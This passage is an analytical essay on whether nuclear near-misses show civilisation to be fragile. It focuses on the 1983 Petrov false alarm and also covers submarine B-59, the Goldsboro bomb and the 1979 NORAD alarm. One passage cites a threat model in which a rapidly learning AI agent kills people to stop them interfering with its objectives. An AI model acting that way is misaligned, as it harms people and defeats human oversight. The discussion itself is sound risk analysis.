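# How robust human civilisation is to catastrophe, and what near-misses such as the Petrov incident show

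## What it would mean for civilisation to be fragile, and the argument from near-misses

Since 1945 the nuclear-armed states have had dozens of false alarms, accidents and confrontations that might have led to nuclear war. Writers on catastrophic risk cite these incidents to argue that if civilisation has repeatedly come within one decision of disaster, it is more fragile than its long survival suggests. The best-known case dates from September 1983, when a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged a satellite warning of an American missile attack to be false. In *Too Close for Comfort*, a study for the London policy institute Chatham House, Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) listed that night among thirteen cases of near nuclear use and concluded that the world had been lucky. The French analyst Bruno Tertrais (2017) disagreed, arguing in *"On The Brink"—Really?* that no incident since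 the Second World War has come close to nuclear war.

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) cite those two works in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* to show how far specialists disagree. Their dataset holds 60 incidents, including the nuclear attacks of 1945. They decline to rate how close each incident came to nuclear war, because closeness is a matter of historical interpretation. We would expect an alarm to end with no missile fired if the safeguards worked, but also if nuclear war was only narrowly avoided.

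### The terms

A near-miss is an event that could have led to a catastrophe but did not, such as two airliners passing within metres of each other. The safety margin is how much more would have had to go wrong for the catastrophe to happen. Two passes that look the same from the ground can have different margins. The margin was almost zero if neither pilot had seen the other plane and only a gust kept them apart, but wider if a collision alarm was about to sound in both cockpits.

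Which events count as near-misses depends partly on how the term is defined. In *Historical Case Study*, the political scientist Andrew Bennett defines it broadly, including false alerts that reached senior leaders, alerts that raised the readiness of nuclear forces, coups that disturbed control of the weapons, and the mere presence of nuclear-capable ships or aircraft in a conflict. He counts thirteen contexts in which nuclear weapons might have been used accidentally or without authorisation, and separately twelve in which leaders contemplated using them deliberately. His list includes the British ships that carried nuclear weapons to the Falklands in 1982 but not the September 1983 alarm.

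Robustness is the ability to keep functioning through a shock, as a country does when it loses a harvest but still feeds its people from stores and imports. Resilience is the ability to recover after functioning has been lost, as Hiroshima's people did when they rebuilt their city, though they could draw on the rest of Japan. Collapse is the lasting loss of large-scale states, trade and industry over most of the world, but with some people surviving. The end of Roman rule in western Europe was too local to count as collapse in this sense.

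An existential catastrophe is worse still, since it means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020), a book by an Oxford philosopher, counts a worldwide collapse as existential only if it is unrecoverable, and leaves out new dark ages, terrible as they would be. A war could therefore kill hundreds of millions of people without being an existential catastrophe, provided the survivors' descendants eventually rebuilt.

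### Three margins

Several barriers stand between an ordinary mishap and human extinction, and they can differ greatly in strength. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), distinguish three. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting. Response keeps one that has started from becoming global. Resilience, in their usage, keeps a global catastrophe from ending in extinction, either because some people escape it or because survivors rebuild.

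They write the probability that a given risk causes extinction as a product:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the catastrophe starts, g the chance that it then becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. Suppose, for illustration, that c is 1 in 10, g is 1 in 2 and e is 1 in 100. Then p is 1 in 2,000. Halving any one factor halves p, so a measure's effect on p depends on the proportion by which it reduces a factor. Cutting c by five percentage points would halve p, while the same cut in g would lower p by only a tenth. The same breakdown works for collapse if e stands for the chance that survivors never recover.

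Some barriers work better against some dangers than against others. Astronomers may be able to find and deflect a large asteroid, and governments can store food for the dark years after an impact, but nobody can contain the damage once the asteroid has struck, so g is close to 1. An epidemic grows in many small steps, so people have repeated chances to intervene. Once begun, a nuclear war is more like the asteroid than the epidemic. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call it a leverage risk, because a few people at the top of a chain of command can set off enormous destruction in very few steps.

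The same weapons can also defeat the last barrier in more than one way. In one of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' examples, a false alarm triggers a war, and the resulting nuclear winter, a global cooling caused by soot from burning cities, leaves the planet unable to feed anyone. In another, a conventional war escalates and some people survive, but their descendants never regain the technology that would have saved them from a later disaster.

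So a civilisation can be strong in one respect and weak in another. People live all over the planet, some isolated for months at a time and some with years of stored food, which improves humanity's chances after a war but does nothing to stop a false alarm from starting one. Nuclear near-misses are direct evidence only about c, so drawing a conclusion about civilisation from them also requires evidence about g and e from elsewhere.

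### The argument

Spelled out, the argument from near-misses runs as follows.

1. In some near-misses, catastrophe would have followed had one small thing gone differently.
2. No dependable safeguard secured that small thing.
3. Such incidents recur often enough to make a catastrophe likely in time.
4. The catastrophe would have crippled or ended civilisation.

Conclusion: civilisation's safety margin is thin.

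The opening premise is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if some event had gone differently, and nobody can rerun the event to check. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 reportedly ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's commander, refused his consent. Ord writes that Arkhipov was aboard that submarine rather than one of the other three "by the purest luck". Baum and colleagues also give a second account, in which the submarine was never close to firing. Even if the first account is right, it is unclear how likely a launch was. Bennett asks whether one objector among three officers means a chance of one in three, or whether Arkhipov usually won such arguments, and he doubts that historians will ever have the information to settle such questions.

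Premise 2 distinguishes luck from design. A safeguard is dependable if it would have worked on a different night with a different person on duty. Lewis and colleagues think many of the known cases fail this test because individuals prevented nuclear use, often against protocol. Arms Control Wonk (2019), a blog on nuclear policy, likewise credits a sense of human connectedness and says that deterrence theory, diplomacy and arms control do not explain the outcomes. The safeguard can also be a calculation, as it was when scientists involved in the first nuclear tests worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Beard and Bronson (2023) mention this worry in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*.

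The premise about recurrence rests on how small risks add up. If the chance of nuclear war were a steady 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in a century would be about 63 per cent; at 0.1 per cent a year, it would be a little under 10 per cent. The number of incidents is uncertain. Most known incidents involve the United States, which, according to Bennett, has declassified more of the relevant documents than any other state. Outsiders know least about France, Britain, China, North Korea, India, Pakistan and Israel. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that their thirteen cases may be the full list or only the known part of a far longer list.

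Without premise 4, the argument would show at most that the margin against nuclear war is thin. That would be grave, but a civilisation might still have wide margins against the damage spreading or against failing to recover. Lewis and colleagues themselves describe the extreme scenario of nuclear winter as controversial, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call it an open question how likely a collapse is to become permanent.

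A fifth premise is that the habits and institutions that left so little room for error with nuclear weapons will leave as little with artificial intelligence. Ord reasons in this direction when he goes from B-59 to the warning that humanity's destructive powers are still growing, and names advanced AI among the dangers that may exceed nuclear war. This premise needs its own defence, because a record of averted accidents is at best indirect evidence about unforeseen harms. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify war by false alarm as an accident, meaning a harm that people foresaw as possible. Their AI scenario, in which rapid learning produces an agent that kills people to stop them from interfering with its objectives, begins with a harm that the agent's makers did not foresee.

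### The rival reading

The same incidents can also be read as tests that the safeguards passed. Several more people and procedures stand between an alarm and a missile launch, so one officer's decision settled the outcome only if all of them would have failed together. Armed forces have officers monitor the screens because they know that sensors err. An officer who doubts an implausible warning is therefore doing the job, and that judgement shouldn't be counted as luck. Bennett thinks that leaders have underestimated nuclear risks, but he considers false alarms outside a crisis unlikely to lead to nuclear use by themselves. He also notes that American nuclear weapons have been in thirty-six serious accidents without an accidental nuclear detonation, and that the weapons carry redundant safety devices.

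The long record of non-use is also evidence about the risk. In *How Dangerous?*, the historian Francis Gavin (2020), a critic of what he calls nuclear alarmism, observes that nuclear-armed states have gone through countless crises, and even wars, without using the weapons again after August 1945, and that the last real threat of thermonuclear war was arguably the Cuban missile crisis. If alarms come often and never end in war, then the conversion probability, the chance that a near-miss of a given kind becomes the catastrophe, may be very small. That probability can also change, since people act on what frightens them. President Kennedy predicted perhaps 25 nuclear-armed states by the end of the 1970s. Beard and Bronson count ten that have ever built the weapons and give campaigners, scientists and treaties part of the credit, though they still call humanity lucky to have survived.

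On this reading, premise 4 is also in doubt, because a war that destroyed the countries fighting it might leave others able to feed themselves and rebuild.

The harmless ending of a near-miss doesn't show whether safeguards or luck prevented a war. Someone who treats every such ending as proof of sound safeguards could never find a near-miss alarming, while someone who always puts it down to luck could never recognise a safeguard that worked. To judge between these explanations, we need to know who would have had to do what, in which order, and with how much time, for the incident to become a war. For false alarms, that means knowing how a warning travels.

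### From a warning to a launch

An early-warning system consists of satellites and radars that detect missile launches and report them to commanders. Satellites can detect the heat of a missile's engines soon after launch, while radars detect the missile later, as it comes over the horizon. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, so leaders have less time than that to assess a warning and decide how to respond.

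How much a warning matters depends on how a state plans to respond to it. A state can ride out the attack and retaliate with whatever survives. It can launch from under attack, firing after the first warheads have exploded and while others are still on their way. Or it can launch on warning, firing once sensors detect an attack but before any warhead lands. Launch on warning protects missiles that the attack might destroy in their silos, but it allows a false alarm to start a war. Baum and colleagues describe the same trade-off for alert levels, since forces ready to fire at short notice are thought to deter an attack better but also raise the chance of an accidental launch. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's fact sheet *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, written when the world had nearly 15,000 nuclear weapons, estimated that roughly 1,800 American and Russian weapons were ready for immediate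 launch.

According to Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), the Soviet Union considered and rejected launch on warning in the late 1960s. American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, so Soviet planners expected to have weapons left after an attack. They also lacked the forward radars that gave American leaders several extra minutes of warning. They chose to absorb an attack before retaliating, and in the early 1980s began moving towards launching while under attack.

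Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, reconstructs the steps from a Soviet early warning to a decision to launch. In peacetime the missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The early-warning system would raise an alarm and grade it, for example as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. Officers at one or more command centres would probably check the alarm before it reached the General Staff, though the gravest kind may have been passed on automatically. The General Staff's duty officer would then set up a conference call that is believed to have included the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would send a preliminary command, which opened the channels for a launch order but did not order a launch. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear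 explosions on Soviet soil. The leaders would decide whether to fire only after receiving that confirmation.

A false alarm produces no explosions, so under this procedure it should not have led to a launch order. But the equipment did allow leaders to launch on the warning alone if they chose to take that risk. Podvig also relies on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, because documents on Soviet nuclear accidents are almost non-existent. Present-day Russia may differ. In its published 2020 doctrine, Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons on receiving reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, and a 2024 revision adds massive launches of other air and space weapons. Podvig sees this as a clear sign that launch on warning is possible, but not that it is the preferred option, and he suspects that the underlying procedures have changed little.

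The same alarm is also more dangerous in a crisis. Bennett writes that warning and decision systems then become more tightly linked, safeguards are relaxed, and leaders have less time to decide and are more inclined to interpret an ambiguous signal as a real attack. Relations between Moscow and Washington were extremely tense in the autumn of 1983.

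## The 1983 Soviet false alarm and what would have happened without Petrov

The alarm sounded shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983 at Serpukhov-15, a secret command centre south of Moscow. Its crew monitored Oko ("eye"), a set of satellites that watched American missile fields for the heat of rocket engines. The Soviet Union had formally accepted the system for service only nine months earlier. Forden, Podvig and Postol explained in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) that ground radars might give Soviet leaders 15 minutes' warning of an attack, and the satellites might extend that to 30.

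Each satellite climbed to about 32,000 kilometres above northern Europe, where it viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, close to the edge of the Earth's disc. The designers had good reasons to use this angle: a rising missile would soon stand out against black space, and sunlight reflected from clouds would pass through a long stretch of air, which absorbs much of the infrared light the sensors were probably built to detect.

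Forden and colleagues calculated from the orbits that, when the alarm went off, a line from the satellite Cosmos 1382 through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana would have pointed at the sun. They guess that high clouds lay over the base, above most of the air that would have absorbed the light. Near the equinox, such clouds could reflect sunlight towards the satellite like a mirror instead of scattering it. This explanation is compatible with the official Soviet finding. According to Podvig, a commission reportedly concluded that the software had wrongly processed a signal received in difficult lighting.

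### The night at Serpukhov-15

Petrov was a 44-year-old lieutenant colonel who normally worked on the system's software and had written the instructions for its technical staff. He described the night to the Danish journalist who wrote Libak (2004), *Nuclear War*. A siren wailed, and a light on the wall map marked an American base that had apparently fired a missile. He first thought that it would arrive in forty minutes and that a single missile did not make a nuclear war. Then the computer reported more launches, until there were five.

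Petrov telephoned the duty officer at the warning system's headquarters, about 100 kilometres away. The officer could already see the alarm, and told him to take it easy and do his job. Petrov reckoned that he and his crew of about a hundred had 8 to 10 minutes to decide whether the warning was false. They checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction.

Several things made Petrov doubt the computer. He had learned in training that an American attack would be massive, and five missiles would leave the Soviet Union able to destroy much of the United States in return. Operators could also see the satellite's images, which did not show the bright trail of a rising missile. He had noticed earlier that the line between day and night was crossing the United States as the satellite came into position, which he thought might upset its calculations. According to a later Chatham House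 case study, the console also gave the warning the highest grade of reliability, which the system should not have been able to reach in those conditions.

Many accounts also list the lack of radar confirmation among his reasons. It was weak evidence in the first minutes, because the missiles of a real attack would still have been below the radars' horizon. It became informative only later, when real warheads should have come into view.

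Petrov telephoned headquarters again and reported a false alarm. He later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50. According to Sweeney (2022), *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, he could relax only about 23 minutes later, by which time the missiles should have struck.

Petrov's superiors first praised him, but a commission then questioned him and reprimanded him for failing to keep his log. One commander had promised to recommend him for a medal, but he never received it. Petrov thought that rewarding him would have meant blaming the scientists who had designed the system. Its engineers rewrote the software to filter out the kind of reflections that had caused the false alarm. From the next year, the Soviet Union apparently also kept a backup satellite in geostationary orbit, so that two satellites would see the missile fields from very different angles.

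The public knew nothing of the incident for about a decade. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) credits the disclosure to Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces in 1983. Podvig cites the version of Votintsev's memoirs published in a Russian military history journal in 1993, but some other accounts date the disclosure to 1998. In 1999 David Hoffman of the *Washington Post* published an interview with Petrov, and Hoffman's later book, *The Dead Hand*, is the main source for most retellings in English.

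### Whether he kept silent

In some of these retellings, Petrov tells nobody about the alert. Sweeney writes that Petrov decided not to notify his superiors, the Arms Control Association writes that he refused to pass the alert to Moscow, and Forden and colleagues wrote that he took no action. But in the interview with Libak, Petrov describes the call in which he reported a false alarm, and both Chatham House and Podvig follow that version. It is better supported because it comes from Petrov himself. The other version may have grown out of it, if later writers took his refusal to report the attack warning as genuine to mean that he reported nothing.

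The difference matters for the counterfactual because an officer can stop an alarm by staying silent only if it reaches his superiors through him. Russia Matters states that the alerts went to the General Staff automatically. Podvig thinks so too, and Petrov's memory of a superior who could already see the warning supports this. In 2000 Forden and colleagues had called it only a possibility, which they inferred from Petrov's recollection that the General Staff were calling him for information. If the alerts did go automatically, silence would not have stopped the alarm. Petrov's contribution was his judgement that it was false.

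The accounts also disagree on smaller points. Petrov told Libak that the first launch appeared at a base on the American east coast, while Forden and colleagues place it in Montana. Chatham House writes that bad weather prevented a visual check, whereas Podvig writes that the crew made the check and saw no missile. Most of this testimony dates from at least fifteen years after the event, so a reconstruction should not rest on any single detail.

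### The case that he prevented a war

In the popular version, Petrov alone kept a faulty satellite from triggering a Soviet nuclear attack. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Man Who Saved the World* is slightly more cautious, crediting him with a decision that may have saved the world from all-out nuclear war.

There is a serious case for this view, and it starts with Soviet fears of an American attack, which an alarm in autumn 1983 would have confirmed. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, started Operation RYaN, a worldwide search by Soviet intelligence for signs of a surprise American attack. According to Chatham House, agents sent home inflated reports, which made their superiors want more. By 1983 Andropov led the country. In March of that year President Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire and announced a missile defence programme, and NATO was preparing to put new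 American missiles in West Germany. In November, after the false alarm, Soviet leaders reportedly suspected that a NATO exercise, Able Archer 83, was cover for a real attack.

Soviet forces had also just acted on a mistaken identification. On 1 September a fighter pilot shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed over Soviet territory, killing all 269 people aboard. Ground controllers had confused it with an American reconnaissance aircraft, and they did not reconsider when the pilot reported flashing lights of the kind an airliner carries. This shows that a chain of officers can pass along an error without correcting it, although shooting down one intruder was a far smaller step than starting a nuclear war.

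Chatham House estimates that the Soviet side also had only 8 to 15 minutes for checks. Bruce Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command who knew Petrov, believed that Soviet leaders would have retaliated if they had received a report that an attack was under way and had a couple of minutes to decide. Andropov was gravely ill with kidney disease and died the following February. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general who knew him, said that Andropov deeply distrusted American leaders.

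Supporters add that another officer might well have confirmed the attack. Petrov was on duty that night in place of a colleague, and in 2013 he told the BBC that any of his fellow officers would have reported the attack as real. Blair thought Petrov was unusual because he had not been trained to treat the computer's output as final. But in 2004 Petrov had told Libak that it was difficult to know whether others would have acted differently.

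None of this establishes what the leadership would have done with a confirmed alarm. The CIA historian Benjamin Fischer argues in *A Cold War Conundrum* that tension was high but fears of war were exaggerated, because the superpowers were not facing each other in any crisis likely to escalate into nuclear war. Andropov's illness may have made him more fearful, but it would also have made him harder to bring into an urgent conference call, and a delay would have given more time to discover that the alarm was false.

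### Podvig's objection

In 2022 Podvig questioned the popular claim about what would have happened if Petrov had not contradicted the computer, and he developed his doubts in his 2025 paper. He does not dispute Petrov's account of his own actions, and he thinks that contradicting the computer took courage, because the designers were proud that machines rather than people made the assessment.

The alarm went automatically up the chain of command, where three centres above Petrov's would assess it: the command post of the early-warning army, the main command centre of the Air Defence Forces, and the command centre of the General Staff. Only the last could start the procedure that led to the political leadership. Podvig finds no evidence that any of the higher centres was ready to accept the alarm as real, or that the General Staff considered acting on it. False alarms had reached the General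 Staff fairly regularly before. Petrov's report helped his superiors reach the right assessment, but Podvig thinks they would probably have reached it anyway.

If they had not, Podvig thinks the leaders would at most have issued the preliminary command and waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. "Nobody would've pressed the button," he says in Korducki (2025), *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*.

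A preliminary command would still have been a serious step. Podvig notes that the threshold for issuing one was not especially high, because it did not order a launch. It would also have authorised at least one reserve command post to order a launch if that post detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. A false alarm alone could not have met those conditions, but the command would have removed one safeguard at a tense time, leaving fewer to stop a second error.

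Podvig acknowledges that the incident was the kind of event that could set the command chain in motion, and that the attention it received from military leaders shows it was more serious than other false alarms. His position seems to have shifted, however. In 2000, he, Forden and Postol called the incident "all but disastrous", but in 2025 he considers its danger somewhat exaggerated. He doesn't claim to know what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm.

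Russia's mission to the United Nations made a similar argument when Petrov received an award there in 2006, stating that neither superpower would have considered using nuclear weapons based on data from a single system. The mission had an interest in presenting Soviet command as safe, and its statement is weaker evidence than Podvig's more detailed account of the procedure.

### The dispute over Soviet posture

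Much of Podvig's argument depends on the claim that Soviet forces would have waited for explosions before firing. If the Soviet Union instead practised launch on warning in 1983, the only remaining checks between a confirmed alarm and a launch were three centres and a conference call.

His evidence comes partly from people who worked inside the system. He relies heavily on a book by Valery Yarynich, a specialist on Soviet nuclear command, for the command procedure, and on his own interview with Gennady Khromov for the thinking behind it. Khromov said Soviet leaders might not have retaliated against a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, presumably because they would have taken it for an accident. That suggests some tolerance for an alarm involving only a handful of missiles.

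One Soviet document suggests that the military expected only about 15 per cent of its mobile missile launchers to survive an attack, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Planners who considered that enough had less reason to fire early. They also doubted their warning equipment. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, judged that the system could detect a massive attack but could not reliably detect individual launches. The five apparent launches in 1983 were much closer to individual launches than to a massive attack.

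Other specialists describe Soviet posture differently. Dvorkin (2015), a Russian analyst writing for the Carnegie Endowment, lists launch on warning as one of three kinds of strategic strike that arose during the Cold War, alongside a first strike and a retaliatory strike. Blair argued that the whole Soviet system was on hair-trigger alert in 1983, expecting an attack and prepared to answer it very quickly. In 2000, Forden and colleagues reported that Russian experts said a launch under attack required the detection of a massive strike under Russian doctrine, while some Western analysts believed a smaller one would do.

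Part of the dispute may be about words. Russian strategists use the term *otvetno-vstrechny udar*, roughly a retaliatory strike that meets the attack on its way. Podvig translates it as launch under attack, but English texts often use launch on warning. Two writers who agree on the Russian term can therefore disagree in English about whether the missiles leave before or after the first explosion.

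The remaining disagreement is about substance, and Podvig's evidence on it is more specific. Dvorkin's list shows that planners recognised the option of launching on warning, and Podvig accepts that the equipment allowed it, but it does not follow that commanders would have chosen it that September. Blair's argument is more about the mood within the Soviet system than its procedure. Chatham House thinks the false alarm could very easily have led to nuclear war, but it also believes that the Soviet posture was to launch under attack.

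Soviet practice in the 1970s is an imperfect guide to 1983, because in the early 1980s the Soviet Union was changing its procedures and giving early warning a larger role. Frightened leaders might also have departed from the planned procedure, particularly if they believed that the first warheads would kill them.

Even with those reservations, the popular version claims more than the evidence supports. A mistaken report from Petrov would have removed one of several barriers to a launch, and others would still have had to fail. The first premise of the argument from near-misses therefore does not hold for this incident if the small thing that went right was Petrov's telephone call alone. The weaker claim that his call reduced a risk of unknown size still holds.

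### How much three more layers would have helped

How much the higher centres reduced the risk depends on whether they would have made the same mistake together. Suppose that Petrov had confirmed the attack, and that each of the three centres above him would mistake a false alarm for a real one 1 time in 10. These figures are invented for illustration. If the centres erred independently, the chance that all three would be fooled is

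0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 1 in 1,000. At the other extreme, a single shared cause might account for every mistake, so that whenever one centre was fooled the others were too. The chance that all three would be fooled is then 1 in 10, and the second and third centres add no protection.

Most real systems fall somewhere in between. Let q be the chance that a shared cause fools all three centres at once, and let r be the chance that any one of them errs independently when there is no such cause. The chance that all three are fooled is then

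q + (1 − q) × r³

If q is 0.02, r must be about 0.08 for each centre to keep its overall error rate of 1 in 10. The formula then gives a joint failure probability of about 0.02, or 1 in 50. A shared cause that appears 2 times in 100 makes joint failure about twenty times as likely as it would be if errors were independent. Nearly all of this risk comes from the shared cause, so adding a fourth centre of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

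Nobody has published the figures needed to calculate q for 1983, but the record contains possible shared causes. All three centres would have been judging an alarm from one satellite system. The South China Morning Post's *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world* reports that more than 30 computer checks confirmed the attack. If the checks examined the same signal, they are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the reflected sunlight had in fact reached the sensor. A program could confirm that the signal was strong and correctly processed without showing that it came from a missile.

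Chatham House also reports that readings from other Oko satellites matched the first warning. This is hard to reconcile with Forden and colleagues' explanation, which depends on one particular satellite being in line with the base and the sun. If the other readings did match, the danger of a shared error was greater than the usual account implies.

Petrov's report would have been another shared influence on the officers above him, who had less direct access to the satellite data and relied partly on his centre's assessment. If he had confirmed the attack, they would have received a computer error that an experienced engineer had endorsed. The whole chain of command also shared a fear of an American surprise attack.

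Other shared influences could have led officers at every level to doubt the alarm for the same reasons as Petrov. Operators widely regarded the warning system as unreliable, and they expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis and to begin with a massive attack rather than five missiles. An earlier incident suggests that a false signal need not fool everyone who receives it. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the missile forces, and only one obeyed. Going on alert is a much smaller matter than judging whether an attack has begun, so that ratio cannot be applied directly to 1983.

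The higher centres also had information that Petrov's centre lacked, because the early-warning army ran the radars as well as the satellites. Sunlight on clouds over Montana could not produce a missile track on a radar. Missiles would have taken about half an hour to arrive, and the radars could give up to 15 minutes' warning, so the absence of tracks should have begun to count against the alarm about halfway through the supposed flight. A shared satellite error could have misled all three centres until then, but the alarm would have become harder to believe with each further minute that the radars detected nothing.

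The rule of waiting for nuclear explosions was even more independent of the satellite warning, because no error in the satellites or their software could have caused an explosion. This safeguard would have failed only if the leaders had abandoned their own procedure within the half hour. Historians depend on memoirs and interviews, and cannot tell from them how likely Andropov and his generals were to do that.

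## How close the other near-misses came

Petrov's report was one of several barriers, so the 1983 alarm was probably further from nuclear war than most retellings imply. Few other near-misses have been reconstructed in as much detail. Popular lists tend to rank them by how frightening they sound, which is a poor guide to how much more would have had to go wrong to cause a catastrophe.

### A test for closeness

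Near-misses are better compared by what still had to happen for a catastrophe at each incident's worst moment. The barriers that remained matter more than the ones that had already failed. Even after three of four safeguards fail, the margin is still wide if the fourth almost never fails. A system with only one safeguard may have a narrow margin before anything goes wrong.

How close an incident came to catastrophe also depends on whether the remaining barriers were independent, because one shared error could make several of them fail, as it could have at the command centres above Petrov.

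The quality of the evidence also matters, including who saw the event, how long afterwards they described it, and what they stood to gain or lose by doing so. Thin evidence leaves more uncertainty about how dangerous an incident was, but it doesn't make the incident more or less dangerous.

Comparing near-misses also requires saying which catastrophe each one nearly caused. It could be an accidental explosion, a single nuclear shot at sea, a strike on a battlefield or a full exchange between two nuclear powers. An incident can come close to causing an accidental explosion and still be far from causing a full exchange.

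### Submarine B-59

Four Soviet diesel submarines left Kola Bay for Cuba on 1 October 1962. Each carried one nuclear torpedo, according to the National Security Archive (2022), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents. Lewis and colleagues put the number at three, but a Soviet planning report from September 1962 supports the lower figure.

By late October American ships and aircraft were hunting the submarines and dropping small explosive charges to signal them to surface. Washington had told Moscow about the signals, but nobody had told the submarine commanders. Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was aboard one of the boats, B-59. He later recalled temperatures of 50°C in the compartments, carbon dioxide at several times the normal level, and sailors fainting.

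The witnesses disagree about what happened on 27 October. *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002) printed the most famous version, which comes from Vadim Orlov, who led B-59's radio intercept team. By Orlov's account, Captain Valentin Savitsky could not reach Moscow and thought war might already have begun. He ordered his men to ready the nuclear torpedo and shouted that they would die but sink the Americans too. He then calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

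Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, placed the crisis after B-59 surfaced. In his account, given to the National Security Archive in 2012, the American planes and searchlights convinced Savitsky that he was under attack, and he called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo. But a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down from the conning tower. Arkhipov, who was still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, called the captain back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

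Arkhipov himself spoke about the night in public only once, in 1997. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he said that a searchlight dazzled the captain so badly that he physically could not give orders. When the captain's sight returned, he saw that the plane was firing past the boat. Arkhipov mentioned neither a nuclear order nor his own role in preventing one. But he was answering a newspaper article that he thought defamed the Soviet navy, so his silence is weak evidence that no such order existed. He did say that the captain might have dived by instinct after the first burst of cannon fire, and that once the boat was underwater, nobody would have asked whether the plane had been shooting at it or around it.

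Orlov and Ketov did not witness the exchange on the tower. Two other officers aboard, Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, also describe an order to prepare the torpedo. According to Peace News, they and Orlov all place the order before the submarine surfaced. However, the encyclopedia article *Soviet submarine B-59* reports that other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given the order.

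If B-59's captain did order the nuclear torpedo readied, several steps remained before it could be fired. The order had to reach the torpedo officer, and the warhead needed some preparation, as The National Interest's *Exposed* points out. According to Lewis and colleagues, the other three boats needed only the captain and the political officer to agree, but B-59 also needed Arkhipov's agreement. A captain might also ready a torpedo without having decided to fire it. Nikolai Shumkov, captain of B-130, readied his torpedoes mainly because he feared that his political officer would report any reluctance.

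These barriers were not very independent. Everyone aboard had endured the same heat, bad air, explosions and silence from Moscow, and a frightened captain might have persuaded a frightened political officer to agree with him. In Ketov's version, the remaining protection looks even more accidental, since it depended on a blocked stairway and on Arkhipov being able to see a signal lamp.

A nuclear explosion among American warships might not have led to general war, but restraint was less likely than usual that day. Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, cites President Kennedy's belief that the crisis carried a chance of war "between one in three and even", but questions how serious the threat was. Kennedy did not know about the nuclear torpedoes. The B-59 incident was probably the closest anyone came to firing a nuclear weapon during the Cold War, but the testimony is not enough to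 establish whether Savitsky was minutes from doing so or had an outburst that ended in seconds.

### The bomb at Goldsboro

On 24 January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of nearly four megatons. One hit a field at high speed. The other came down under its parachute and landed almost intact. It went through most of the steps of a real attack. Its pins pulled out, its timers ran, and the impact triggered a firing signal, but a switch that the crew had left on "safe" stopped it.

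Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapon safety at the Sandia laboratory, reviewed the accident in 1969. Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, quotes his conclusion that one simple low-voltage switch had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe. Jones thought a short circuit could credibly have armed the bomb as the plane broke up.

Only one of the bomb's four safety devices, the switch, protected against a detonation after an accidental release. Engineers had designed the other three to operate when a bomb left its aircraft, and a disintegrating aircraft releases its bombs much as a crew would. The safety margin was therefore narrow from the start, although retellings often say that three devices failed, which makes it sound as if the margin shrank during the accident. The switch was also not fully independent of the crash, since the same tearing metal that released the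 bomb might have sent current down the wrong wire.

Some weapons engineers have replied that the switch worked as designed, which is true of the bomb that landed intact. The case of the second bomb is less reassuring because searchers found its switch in the "armed" position, though engineers later attributed this to the impact.

The evidence here is better than for B-59, since investigators could take the hardware apart. Lewis and colleagues report that in 1957 the military's special weapons project proposed limiting a hydrogen bomb's chance of exploding accidentally to less than 1 in 10 million over a ten-year life. A weapon that relied on a single switch, which Jones thought a stray current could close, was unlikely to meet that standard in a crash. There were hazards besides crashes. Eight days before Goldsboro, at Lakenheath in England, a pilot starting the engines of a fighter carrying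 a hydrogen bomb accidentally dropped his fuel tanks, which ruptured on the runway.

The Goldsboro accident of January 1961 came very near a nuclear detonation but was much further from starting a war. An explosion would have been one of the worst disasters in American history. It would have led to nuclear war only if American leaders had mistaken it for a Soviet attack and retaliated. That mistake was less likely because there was no acute crisis at the time, and there would have been only one explosion and no missiles on radar.

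### False alarms at NORAD and in Russia

The American warning system had more than one safeguard that could distinguish an accident from an attack, whereas Goldsboro had only one. On 9 November 1979 the computers of NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, fed data from a training exercise into the live warning displays. Officers saw what looked like a massive Soviet attack. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not aboard.

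Petrov was suspicious because his alarm showed far fewer missiles than he expected in a real attack. This alarm showed hundreds, as an officer would expect, because exercise writers try to make an attack realistic. The staff resolved the alarm in about six minutes by checking sensors that the training data had not affected. Lewis and colleagues credit NORAD's access to a separate radar system, PAVE PAWS, which had detected nothing.

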